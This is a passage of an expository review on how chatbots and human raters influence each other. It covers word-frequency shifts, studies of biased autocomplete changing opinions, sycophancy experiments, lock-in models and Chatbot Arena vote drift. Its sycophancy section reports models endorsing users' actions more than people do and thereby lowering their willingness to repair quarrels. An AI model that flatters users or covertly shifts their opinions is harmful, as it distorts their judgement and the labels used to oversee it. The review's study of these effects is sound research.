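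Yakura and colleagues found that use of "crucial" rose above its predicted frequency, while Anderson and colleagues found that it fell, based on well over a hundred uses in each period. The word may have been becoming rarer already, with ChatGPT slowing the decline. A before-and-after comparison would then show a fall, while a synthetic control would show a rise relative to the prediction. The choice of podcasts could also explain the discrepancy.

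Anderson and colleagues decline to attribute the changes to chatbots because they have no estimate of what would have happened without them. Words that were already spreading before ChatGPT may have caught on, as "touch base" and "awesome" did in the 2000s. "Align" may have risen because people on technology podcasts now talk about aligning AI with human values. To establish the cause, they would want to follow individual speakers for years and record their chatbot use and vocabulary.

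A synthetic control partly addresses this objection because it compares "delve" with words that had been following the same trend, and the test with earlier dates also helps. Neither can rule out another influence that reached podcasters at the same time as ChatGPT and favoured the same words, but it is hard to think of a plausible one. The larger study is therefore fairly strong evidence that ChatGPT changed how some groups of people speak, at least for a time.

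### Did people start to avoid "delve"?

Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 in podcasts and slightly earlier in scientific writing. In March and April 2024, several papers pointed out words that chatbots overuse, such as "intricate", "pivotal" and "realm". In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) counted words in the abstracts of 1.3 million scientific preprints and found that these words and "delve" became rarer from April 2024 onwards. "Significant", which ChatGPT also favours, kept becoming more common, perhaps because it is too ordinary to arouse suspicion. Geng and Trotta think many researchers kept using chatbots but removed the words that might reveal it.

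A post on the Blog of the APA, *do you delve* (2025), describes how its writer learned to notice the word "delve". The writer had asked ChatGPT to tighten a paragraph, and a data scientist who checked the draft recognised the word as a sign of AI. After that the writer saw it everywhere and felt "a small, smug satisfaction" at catching other people out.

Readers like this one apply the category "sounds like AI" to writers as well as to text. Institutions use such judgements too. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) collects labels that people use to identify AI writing, including Wikipedia shortcuts such as "WP:AIVOCAB". Readers can also apply the category to people who have never used a chatbot. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) quotes the worry that if chatbots sound like African English, people who speak African English will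 sound like chatbots.

If people dropped "delve" to stay out of this category, and experts then had to look for other signs, that would be a looping effect in Hacking's strict sense. Experts have already begun to revise the signs they use. Geng and Trotta recommend tracking more common words instead, and Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, warn that a list of AI words checked in one year soon goes out of date. In their collection of papers from a computing conference, such words spiked around 2024 and then faded.

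The rival explanation is that the models changed. Yakura and colleagues found that editing scientific abstracts with GPT-3.5-turbo raised the odds of "delve" about 380-fold, compared with about 100-fold for GPT-4-turbo and about 40-fold for GPT-4o. GPT-5 lowered the odds to about 0.7 times the human level. *Beyond Via* (2026) also reports that newer models no longer use "delve" and "intricate". Text that people produce with chatbots would then contain fewer "delves" even if nobody was avoiding the word. Experts would still have to update their lists, but this would not be a looping effect in Hacking's sense, because the cause would be a change in the product.

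Geng and Trotta reply that the decline began too early for GPT-4o to have caused it. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, a month after the words started to fall, and people would have needed time to adopt it. This timing is weaker evidence than they suggest, because the April 2024 version of GPT-4-turbo already used "delve" much less than GPT-3.5-turbo did. The pattern also extends beyond a few famous words. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (2026) found that many more style words rose and then fell in computer science abstracts after ChatGPT's release than in earlier years. The paper suggests avoidance of AI detection as one possible cause, but successive models that overuse different words could produce the same pattern.

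Changes in the frequency of individual words don't settle the question either. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) reports that "delve" fell from 0.3% of abstracts from the publisher MDPI in 2024 to 0.1% in 2025, while "underscore", also well known as a chatbot word, rose from 1.6% to 2.5%. If authors were removing every suspicious word, "underscore" should have fallen too, unless "delve" is the only one most of them know.

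Speech is more helpful here, because no model supplies the words. GPT-4o still used "delve" far more than human authors do, so people who only absorbed its style should have kept saying the word more than they used to. A fall below the old level before GPT-5 appeared in August 2025 would therefore be hard to explain unless some people were avoiding the word. Even someone who read only GPT-5's prose would see "delve" just 30% or so less often than in human writing, if the model's edits of scientific abstracts are typical.

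However, the fall below the old level is much less certain than the earlier rise. The confidence interval excludes zero only in the sample across categories, where use of "delve" had never clearly risen. The estimated fall is even larger in sports podcasts, again with no earlier rise. People can avoid a word they never overused, so these falls are compatible with avoidance. They would also appear if the predictions had drifted, since the predictions rely on weights fitted more than three years earlier. Avoidance probably accounts for some of the decline, but an experiment would give better evidence. For example, researchers could tell only half the participants that a word is typical of AI and then record how all of them speak.

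The two explanations may also be connected. Yakura and colleagues describe the newer models' vocabulary as OpenAI's reaction to the reputation of "delve", although their data don't show why the models changed. If OpenAI changed them because users or raters had begun to mark "delve" down, people's dislike of the word reached the models through their labels. Some of the people Juzek and Ward recruited in India already disliked abstracts that opened with it. A rater who picked up "delve" from ChatGPT in 2023 and learned in 2024 that it sounds like AI could have reversed their label for the same pair of answers.

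## How using AI changes opinions and taste

Someone can pick up a chatbot's vocabulary without changing her opinions. But using AI could also change what she writes, what she believes afterwards, or which texts she judges to be better. Researchers have good evidence that AI changes what people write and fair evidence that it changes what they believe, at least for a few minutes. They have very little evidence on whether it changes taste.

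A student who lets an assistant finish her essay on the death penalty may hand in an argument she doesn't accept. This won't necessarily affect the preference labels she gives later. Her beliefs will affect a label if the two answers she compares take different positions, and her taste will affect it if they differ in style.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that offered to continue the text whenever they paused. For half of these people, the researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to argue that social media is good for society, and for the other half, that it is bad.

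Independent judges then classified each sentence. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. Participants composed 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and accepted only 11.5% whole from the assistant. Convenience explains part of the effect, which was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds, but the effect was still about half as large among those who took four to six minutes.

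After the task, the researchers asked participants whether social media is good for society. Of those who had written alone, 35% said yes, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. Opinions shifted by about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction, while the writing had shifted by 0.5. Many people evidently wrote posts that were more one-sided than their opinions.

Only about 14% of participants guessed that the study might concern the assistant's effect on opinions, which makes it less likely that they were trying to please the researchers. Most thought the assistant's suggestions were balanced. Even among people whose views it contradicted, only 30% noticed that it was one-sided.

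Jakesch and colleagues waited until after the task to ask participants what they had thought before it, because asking beforehand might have made people feel committed to their opinions. The assistant seemed to have shifted these recollections too, by 14% of a standard deviation. So a rater who says chatbots haven't changed her views may be comparing her present opinion with a memory that has shifted with it.

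*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) extended this work with two experiments on 2,582 people. Science Advances published it in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, and most did not notice the bias. In *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, the news aggregator Particle.news puts the shift at roughly half a point on a five-point scale.

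*AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, from Neuroscience News, reports that telling some participants about the autocomplete's bias, either before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift in their opinions. This surprised the researchers, because similar warnings can protect people against misinformation. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that telling raters about a model's bias will keep it out of their labels.

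It is less clear why the suggestions work. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that they changed opinions more than ready-written arguments did, so new information can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that people persuade themselves by writing the biased view down. But Particle.news reports that opinions also shifted when people did not accept the suggested text. If so, reading and considering a suggestion may be enough to change someone's opinion.

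### From thinking of ideas to judging them

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues studied what people do while writing with such an assistant (*Reactive Writers*, 2026). They analysed records of 1,291 writing sessions and interviewed 19 other people right after they wrote, replaying each person's session to help them remember it.

Writers normally search their memory for something to say and then find words for it. The AI assistant usually made a suggestion after a pause of about two seconds, often before the writer had finished thinking. The writer then had to read the suggestion and decide whether she agreed, and if she did, she often built on it. Bhat and colleagues call this *reactive writing*.

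A writer is much more likely to find a suggestion acceptable than to have thought of it herself. Without the assistant, she might have thought of her sister's holiday photographs and written about keeping in touch with family. If the assistant mentions cyberbullying first, she may sincerely agree that it's a problem and spend the rest of the post on it. This fits well with Zaller's account of survey answers, in which people respond from whatever comes to mind.

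The session records suggest that the writers in the interviews had less control than they thought. They felt fully in control because they could always edit the text, but when the assistant raised a topic, the finished essay was more likely to cover it, even after the researchers allowed for text that writers had accepted directly. Writers may have introduced some of these topics themselves, since the assistant continues what they have already typed. The interviews support the idea that suggestions gave writers new directions, although they rely on writers' accounts of an influence they hadn't noticed.

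Raters already judge text written by a model, so reactive writing matters most where a developer needs people's own ideas, for example when contractors write questions, example answers or reasons for their choices. A contractor using a chatbot could write all of these in good faith and still contribute mainly the chatbot's ideas.

### Liking AI prose and learning to like it

Developers train chatbots on people's preferences, so people should like the results even if nobody's taste has changed. Finding that people prefer AI prose therefore doesn't show that exposure created the preference. To show that, researchers would have to compare similar people with different amounts of exposure, or the same people before and after exposure.

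In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write a paragraph about each of three political proposals, such as compulsory COVID-19 vaccination. ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek then wrote another version based on the person's notes, full paragraph or rating of the proposal. Participants could edit this version but did so only 23% of the time.

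In 63.0% of 4,503 cases, participants preferred the AI version for explaining their opinion to someone. They preferred their own in 15.7% and had no preference in the rest. Excluding ties, they chose the AI version 80% of the time, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry score gap of about 1.4. Participants had already written their own paragraph, so choosing the AI's saved them no work. About half of those who preferred the AI version said it reflected their opinion better than their own words did.

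Readers who didn't know the source of each paragraph thought the AI versions came from people who were more confident and more extreme. The writers had said they did not want to seem more extreme, but warning them about this made no reliable difference to their choices. The researchers then had a computer pick, from several AI versions, the one closest to the writer's own stance. This cut the exaggeration by about half, but writers then preferred the AI version in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. The same features seem to make a writer sound both confident and extreme, so a developer who trained on these choices could get more exaggeration along with the clarity people wanted.

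The study shows that people like AI text, but it doesn't show that exposure changed their taste, because the researchers did not vary how much AI text participants had seen beforehand.

A smaller study did ask people the same question before and after they used AI. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 81 people who wrote pieces in which personal style matters, such as wedding vows and apology letters. Each person wrote some pieces alone and edited AI drafts for others. Afterwards, their willingness to use AI for this kind of writing had risen by about 0.64 standard deviations, and 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to edit an AI draft in future.

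This change in willingness to use a tool doesn't necessarily involve taste. Participants found writing alone somewhat more effortful, which might be enough to explain the change. The study also had no group that answered both surveys without using AI in between, and the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance.

The study's results on style bear more closely on taste. The edited texts were still much closer to AI text than to what the same people wrote alone, by a computer measure of style. Yet participants thought the edited texts represented their own style just as well as their unaided writing did. They may have missed the remaining signs of AI, noticed them and not cared, or changed their idea of their own style. A single session can't separate these explanations.

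Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared general readers with people who had studied creative writing at leading American programmes. Writers from those programmes and three AI models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. Readers judged pairs of passages without knowing who had written which.

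When the models worked only from instructions and examples, the 516 general readers chose the AI passage for quality about 57% of the time, and the 28 trained readers about 27%. The paper reports these results as odds ratios of 1.82 and 0.13, which are the squares of the odds of choosing the AI passage.

The study did not vary exposure to AI, and the two groups differed in many other ways, so the results don't establish that general readers had become used to chatbot prose while training had protected the others. The trained readers had also written the human passages. None of them judged their own, but they may have favoured a style they had all learned. General readers hardly agreed with one another about quality. Their agreement score was 0.08, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

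Trained readers' dislike of AI writing also depended on which model wrote it. Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of individual authors, which removed many clichés and other recurring patterns from its writing. Trained readers then chose the AI passage for quality 58% of the time, and general readers chose it 70% of the time. The readers' taste may well have stayed the same, since the text itself had changed.

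Yakura and colleagues' picture game comes closer to testing whether taste changes, because the researchers randomly assigned the words each participant encountered and later asked which words people preferred. A similar test for prose could randomly assign people to receive a month of answers in one of two styles, then ask everyone to label the same pairs of answers.

### Why people's liking for flattery matters

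When OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o, it suspected that users' ratings had contributed to the problem. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied how such flattery affects users. They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, and ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. The figures below come from Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title, which covers two experiments with 1,604 participants.

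In one experiment, 804 people read about a dispute in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The researchers randomly gave each person an AI answer that either took the writer's side or agreed with Reddit. Participants then imagined themselves as the writer. Those who had read the sycophantic answer rated themselves 2.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also 1.45 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

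In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had set the chatbot either to endorse the user's actions about as often as commercial models do or to avoid endorsing them. Participants with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to make repairs than the other participants. These effects are smaller than those in the imagined disputes, perhaps because people know much more about their own quarrels.

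Both experiments compared two kinds of AI answer, and neither included a group that received no AI answer. The gap could therefore come partly from the critical answers making people doubt themselves. That would still be an effect of AI on judgement, but it makes it hard to tell how much flattery alone changed people's judgement. The experiments also measured stated intentions, and the researchers didn't check whether people later apologised.

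An exploratory analysis of the answers suggests one cause. The sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often and was less likely to discuss that person's point of view.

In both experiments, people nevertheless rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher for quality, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. This preference can affect later labels in several ways.

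The simplest looping effect can occur without any change in taste, because training on users' ratings would make the next model agree with its users more, whatever they would have wanted beforehand.

An altered belief can also influence a later choice. Suppose a woman asks an AI model about a quarrel she had with her brother and becomes more certain that she was right. If the company then shows her two more answers about the quarrel, and one suggests apologising, she may sincerely think that is bad advice. Her label accurately records her judgement, but an earlier answer helped form it.

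Flattery could also change who supplies the labels. If half of a chatbot's users choose the more agreeable answer 70% of the time, the other half choose it 50% of the time, and everyone gives the same number of labels, agreeable answers win 60% of comparisons. If the first half enjoy the chatbot more and come back twice as often, they supply two-thirds of the labels, and agreeable answers win about 63%. The developer would see what looked like a growing taste for agreement, although no individual's taste had changed.

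Each participant in these experiments judged only one kind of answer, which is more like giving a thumbs-up than choosing between two answers side by side. Seeing a more critical answer next to a flattering one might make people notice the flattery or like it even more.

### How long the effects last, and in whom

The opinion changes described here all come from surveys in the same session as the AI use. Jakesch and colleagues put other questions between the writing task and their main question, but the whole study took about six minutes on average. Cheng and colleagues asked people about their quarrels straight after the conversation with the AI.

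*Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer trial, in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use a chatbot for four weeks. Those who chose to spend more time with it were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. But lonely people may have used it more because they were lonely, and neither loneliness nor dependence is an opinion or a taste in prose.

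The missing follow-up matters because people use chatbots repeatedly, and an experiment that ends after one session can't measure how much of a shift in opinion lasts. Suppose each week's use shifts an opinion by 0.2 standard deviations, and a fixed fraction of the accumulated shift lasts to the next week. The total then approaches 0.2/(1 - fraction kept). It never exceeds 0.2 if none of the shift lasts, approaches 0.4 if half lasts, and approaches 2 if 90% lasts, although people would probably become harder to move well before it reached 2.

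How firmly people hold a view probably affects how long a shift lasts. *When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2024) cites earlier research in which showing people examples that contradict a stereotype briefly reduced their implicit biases but seldom had a lasting effect. Weaker attitudes respond more readily to evidence. Most people's preference between two chatbot answers is presumably weak, so a model should be able to shift it easily, and later influences should be able to reverse the shift just as easily.

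Even a small shift in opinion could matter if it lasted until people gave their labels. If raters were evenly split on an issue and always chose the answer closer to their own view, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations would lead them to choose the favoured side about 58% of the time. The formula for preference training implies that a model that began by arguing each side equally often would then argue the favoured side 96% of the time at λ = 0.1. This is close to a worst case, because real raters weigh many things besides agreement, and Jakesch and colleagues deliberately made their assistant far more one-sided than an ordinary chatbot.

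The participants only partly resemble raters. Jakesch and colleagues and Röttger and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website where people do short online tasks for pay, as did Chakrabarty and colleagues for their general readers. Paid raters may also work online, but developers screen them, give them long guidelines and employ them for weeks. Guidelines could limit the influence of a rater's own opinions, while weeks of reading model answers could increase it. Many raters live in the Global South, but the writing experiments by Jakesch and Röttger used American and British participants. The people who used Cheng and colleagues' chatbot to discuss their own quarrels are a better match for ordinary users whose thumbs-up ratings go into training.

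None of these studies measured a person's preference between the same two texts before and after exposing that person to a model. Glickman and Sharot's *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* measured people's judgements before and after they worked with a biased AI, but the task was to decide whether a group of faces looked more happy or more sad.

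## Whether the whole loop has been observed

Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces comes closer to showing the whole loop than the writing studies do. They trained an AI on people's judgements and measured how it affected other people's judgements, but they did not then train an AI on those later judgements.

### What a full demonstration needs

The whole loop has three steps: people's judgements train a model, the model changes people's judgements, and the changed judgements train a second model that differs measurably from the one the developer would otherwise have got. Observing the last step requires a comparison group. A developer could randomly assign raters to one of two chatbots, as in the month-long test of taste suggested earlier, and then train a new model on each group's labels from the same starting point.

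Two models trained on different labels will always differ a little, so the developer would also need to split one group at random, train a model on each half, and check that models trained on different groups differ more than the models trained on the two halves.

### A network that learned to see sadness

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot report experiments with 1,401 people. In the main experiment, 50 people each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces, each for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more happy or more sad. Exactly half the arrays were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53.1% of the time, a small bias (d = 0.34, measured in standard deviations).

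The researchers trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers, and it classified 65.3% of new arrays as more sad. The network was capable of the task, reaching 96% accuracy when they trained it on the correct answers. Noise in people's answers, which were right only 63% of the time, probably caused the amplification. When the faces don't help predict the label, a network makes the fewest errors by always choosing the more common one. To test this, the researchers trained it on random labels, 53% of them "more sad", and it classified every array as more sad. When they trained it on nearly perfect labels with the same 3-point tilt, its bias stayed at 3 points.

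A new group of 50 people then judged 150 arrays alone and showed no overall bias, answering "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They judged 300 more with the network as a partner. Each time, they answered first, then saw the network's answer and decided whether to change their own. When the network disagreed, they switched 32.7% of the time. More importantly, their first answers shifted too, rising to 56.3% "more sad" on average (d = 0.84) and 61.4% in the last of six blocks. They gave these answers before seeing the network's, so they had learned the bias and were not merely deferring to a partner.

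This didn't happen with human partners. A second group studied the first group's answers, then judged new arrays and chose "more sad" 54.8% of the time, about as often as the first group had. Another 50 people worked with the second group's answers, and the share of "more sad" among their own first answers hardly changed, from 50.6% to 51.5% (d = 0.10).

That comparison changes two things at once, because the human partners were less biased than the network and participants also knew they were human. So Glickman and Sharot swapped the descriptions. People who worked with the network but thought it was a person reached 55.3% by the last block, and people who worked with human answers but thought they came from an AI reached 54.6%. Both the stronger bias and the belief that the answers came from an AI seem to have contributed.

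A further experiment used a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion, which drew white men 85% of the time when asked for financial managers. After people viewed these images, the share of trials on which they picked a white man as the most likely financial manager rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share went from 28.4% to 27.3%. The difference between the two changes was moderate (d = 0.46).

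The study did not test the last step of the loop, because nobody trained a second network on the answers of people who had worked with the first. Labels from those answers would have been 56% "more sad" instead of 53%, and a second network would probably have enlarged the bias further, though this is a prediction.

How long the learned bias lasts is also uncertain, as Glickman and Sharot acknowledge. People in the first group, who worked alone, started at 56.7% and averaged 51.9% after the first block, so a bias in this task can fade with practice. The face task also has a correct answer, which a choice between two chatbot replies often doesn't.

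### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) looked for the loop in ordinary chatbot use. They use "lock-in" to mean that a belief becomes dominant in a population and hard to dislodge. They began with a mathematical model of how this could happen.

In the model, users try to estimate some unknown quantity. Each makes noisy measurements and also consults the same AI, which forms its own estimate partly from theirs. Users treat the AI as an independent source, so they don't realise that it is partly repeating what they told it. Let λ1 be the weight the AI gives to each user's confidence, λ2 the weight each user gives to the AI's, and N the number of users plus the AI. Confidence that passes from the users to the AI and back returns multiplied by:

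(N - 1) × λ1 × λ2

If this product exceeds 1, recycled confidence grows exponentially while new measurements add only a steady amount. Early errors outweigh the later evidence, and the group becomes certain of a wrong value. With 100 users, this happens when both weights exceed 0.1.

The threshold is easy to cross because the AI adds up every user's confidence. If it averaged their confidence instead, λ1 would be 1/(N - 1), the product would equal λ2, and lock-in would require users to trust the AI more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each individual less weight as a group grows. The model also assumes a true value that people can be wrong about, so it applies more directly to factual beliefs than to taste.

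They then simulated the process with 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, each starting with an opinion from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy played an authority that read all the opinions and broadcast a summary, and the others then updated their opinions. On all four topics, the opinions started spread out and ended up bunched near one extreme.

The simulation included no people, and the authority's weights never changed, so it contains neither human learning nor retraining. Since every participant was the same model, some of the agreement could reflect that model's biases. Groups that mix people and AI systems may behave differently. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which groups of AI systems revising stories lost diversity, while groups that included people balanced creativity and diversity better.

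### A year of real chats

The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a public record of conversations on a website that gave people access to OpenAI's models. It covers about 838,000 conversations with 167,000 users over a year. Qiu and colleagues used a language model to list the concepts in each conversation, then arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts grouped under broader ones. They focused on moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages.

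To measure diversity, they take two of these concepts at random and find the smallest branch that contains both. Two related concepts share a small branch, while two unrelated ones meet only near the root. If T is the number of concepts in the whole tree and B the number in the shared branch, then:

diversity = 1 - log(average of T/B) / log(T)

If every pair of concepts in a tree of a million shared a branch of a thousand concepts, T/B would be 1,000 and diversity would be 0.5. Diversity ranges from 0, when the concepts are identical, to 1, when they are unrelated.

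The researchers tested whether the trend in diversity bent downwards when the website switched to a new version of a model. On their main measure, it did at all three switches in their data, two for GPT-3.5-turbo and one for GPT-4. But for the later GPT-3.5 switch, four of the six measures showed no significant change. Over the whole period, diversity on the main measure fell among GPT-4 conversations and rose among GPT-3.5 conversations.

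Different people may have arrived after an update, which could explain part of this. The researchers therefore followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for each person's usual diversity, language and length of conversation, among other things. Switching versions more often was associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but the association was statistically significant for only two, which did not include the main measure (p = 0.07). Because the measures overlap, their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent results would be.

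Changes in tasks are harder to rule out. Qiu and colleagues removed about 98,000 conversations that looked automated, and suggest that people may have divided their work differently between the two models. They reasonably argue that a gradual change of this kind wouldn't produce a sudden bend, but people might also try a new version on different problems as soon as it appears. A brief rush of experiments is a less likely explanation, because the analysis of active users counts effects that persist after a switch.

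The most obvious rival explanation is that the new model answers differently. What a user types next depends on the last reply, so an update can change the conversation even if nobody's opinions have changed. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023) found that GPT-4 answered 97.6% of a set of opinion questions in March 2023 and only 22.1% in June. This shows how abruptly an update can alter conversations about values, although that update is not one of the three in the WildChat analysis, and GPT-3.5's response rate barely changed over the same months.

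More seriously, the analysis never observes users' influence on the model. Qiu and colleagues assume that each version had learned from newer human data, but they don't know which data OpenAI used or what those data changed. Even a real bend would show only that new versions affected what people wrote. A test of the full loop would compare two otherwise identical updates, only one of which had learned from recent users. The researchers call their evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

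### The same models judged for over a year

If exposure has changed raters, their judgements of the same material should change over time. The best public data for checking this come from Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023. Visitors write a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one, for a tie or for "both are bad". *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports that the site had collected about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users by January 2024.

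Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. "Both are bad" votes made up 17.1% of the total, and their share for the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

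New voters account for only part of the rise. Among 24,508 voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month, the increase was 1.90 points a month. When they compared a voter's verdicts on the same pair at different times, it was 2.30 points. Newcomers were also harsher the later they arrived. (A "voter" here is a network address, which several people may share.)

However, voters' choices between two answers hardly changed. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024 (an estimated change of 0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13). Most preference labels record this kind of choice, whereas a thumbs-down is closer to "both are bad". On this evidence, the meaning of a thumbs-down changed between 2023 and 2024, but the ranking of models did not.

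Voters' taste could still have changed while the ranking stayed stable. If voters came to like bullet points more, and both models in a pair used them equally often, neither would gain. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyzes about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a similar site backed by the French government, and separates differences in presentation between models from variation among one model's own answers. Repeating that analysis for each year's votes, on unchanged models, would show whether voters' preference for lists or headings had changed.

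Chen and colleagues also did not hold the questions fixed, because the voting records contain no text. Adjusting for language, subject and difficulty reduced the monthly rise only slightly, to 1.63 points. But people may have learned to ask questions that expose weaknesses in ways not captured by those categories. Among questions that many users had asked, the estimated rise was 1.61 points, but the margin of error included zero.

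The records also don't show how much AI anyone used elsewhere, but the site chooses which models each voter sees, which creates a small experiment on exposure. Voters who had just seen a stronger model were no harsher on the next pair. Seeing one stronger model seems to have little effect, although months of use might have more. Chen and colleagues think people's standards rose as AI improved, but the average quality of the models rose almost steadily over time, so anything else that grew over those months would fit the data equally well.

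### The same people two years later

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 of the 1,500 people who had supplied the PRISM dataset in 2023. By September 2025, the share who used language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, and the share who had never used one had fallen from 19.4% to 2.1%. The researchers showed people what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences.

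This suggests that people's broad wishes are stable, but people asked whether they still agree with their own words have an easy reason to say yes. Wu's participants even defended answers they had rejected. Nearly half of the people asked about their own statements did edit them, mostly in small ways. A statement such as "be honest and concise" also gives little evidence of whether someone now prefers headings.

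The study provides good evidence for the first link. Kirk and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the 2023 labels, once with everyone's labels pooled and once with adjustments for each person. In blind comparisons of four models' first replies, people chose the original 22.0% of the time, the pooled version 28.5% and the personalised version 31.8%. The trained models wrote longer replies, and an automated grader found them more sycophantic. Much of the pooled version's advantage came from length.

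Labels from 2023 still helped to predict what the same people liked in 2025. But nobody had measured the trained models' advantage in 2023, so it might have shrunk or grown since. The researchers also didn't ask people to rate the 2023 replies again. Doing so would have kept the people, questions and answers the same across two years of rapidly growing AI use, though the researchers would still have needed to separate the effect of AI from other changes in people's lives.

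Another study accounts for changes in the texts by comparing human judges with one that cannot change. *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (Zheng, 2026) examined 124,615 human reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, between 2018 and 2025. A language model had also reviewed papers from all those years, using one prompt within a few months of 2025. If both kinds of reviewer had shifted together, the papers would be the likely cause. In 2018–2020, human reviewers scored papers with many long, non-technical words in their abstracts about 0.075 standard deviations higher than typical papers. By 2023–2025, this advantage had fallen to 0.002. In the model's reviews, it fell only from 0.109 to 0.094.

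Human reviewers had apparently stopped rewarding a style that chatbots made easy to produce. However, the reviewers changed over the period, and the yearly estimates are noisy. The human reward was already close to zero in 2020, before recovering somewhat. Zheng also notes that it was near zero for the 2023 conference, whose papers were written before ChatGPT appeared but reviewed afterwards. Like the decline of "delve", this is a move away from the chatbots' style, and a loop driven by such reactions would correct a model's habits instead of reinforcing them.

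None of these long-run comparisons separates changes in taste from changes in the raters and questions. For the last link, researchers have relied on labels they altered themselves. Wu reversed labels at random, and *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024), which proposes a training method for drifting preferences, uses test data in which labels favour helpfulness up to a chosen date and safety after it. Different labels can train a different model, but it remains unknown whether the changes AI causes in real raters are large and consistent enough to have that effect.

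| Link | Best evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| People's judgements train a model | Kirk and colleagues: training on 2023 labels made a model's replies longer and more sycophantic | Published labels from successive rounds of a commercial chatbot |
| The model changes people's judgements | Glickman and Sharot: first answers moved from 49.9% to 56.3% "more sad" | The same test with preferences between chatbot answers, and a follow-up weeks later |
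| Raters' judgements change in ordinary use | Chen and colleagues: the same voters rejected the same pairs of models more often | Fixed questions and answers, and a record of each voter's AI exposure |
| Changed judgements train a different model | Wu: reversing labels artificially weakened reward models | Models trained on labels from people whom an earlier model had changed, and from a comparison group |

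## A mathematical model of repeated collection and retraining

Nobody has yet observed the whole loop in chatbot training, but researchers can calculate where it would lead if they assume a rule for how using the model changes people's judgements. Long before machine learning, economists and sociologists worked on the similar problem that a published forecast can change the event it forecasts.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

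In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, since people would act on any forecast that carried enough authority. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy. For example, if depositors hear that a sound bank is failing, they may all withdraw their money, causing it to fail. In 1954 Herbert Simon, writing about elections, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, showed that a public forecast can change the outcome and still come true.

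Suppose a candidate will get 30% of the vote plus half of whatever share a pollster forecasts, because some voters like to back a winner. A forecast of 50% would produce 55%, but a forecast of 60% would be accurate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, explain why an accurate forecast always exists if the result changes smoothly with the forecast. On a graph of results against forecasts, the result must stay between 0% and 100%, so an unbroken curve has to meet the line where the two are equal.

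### A stable model need not be the best one

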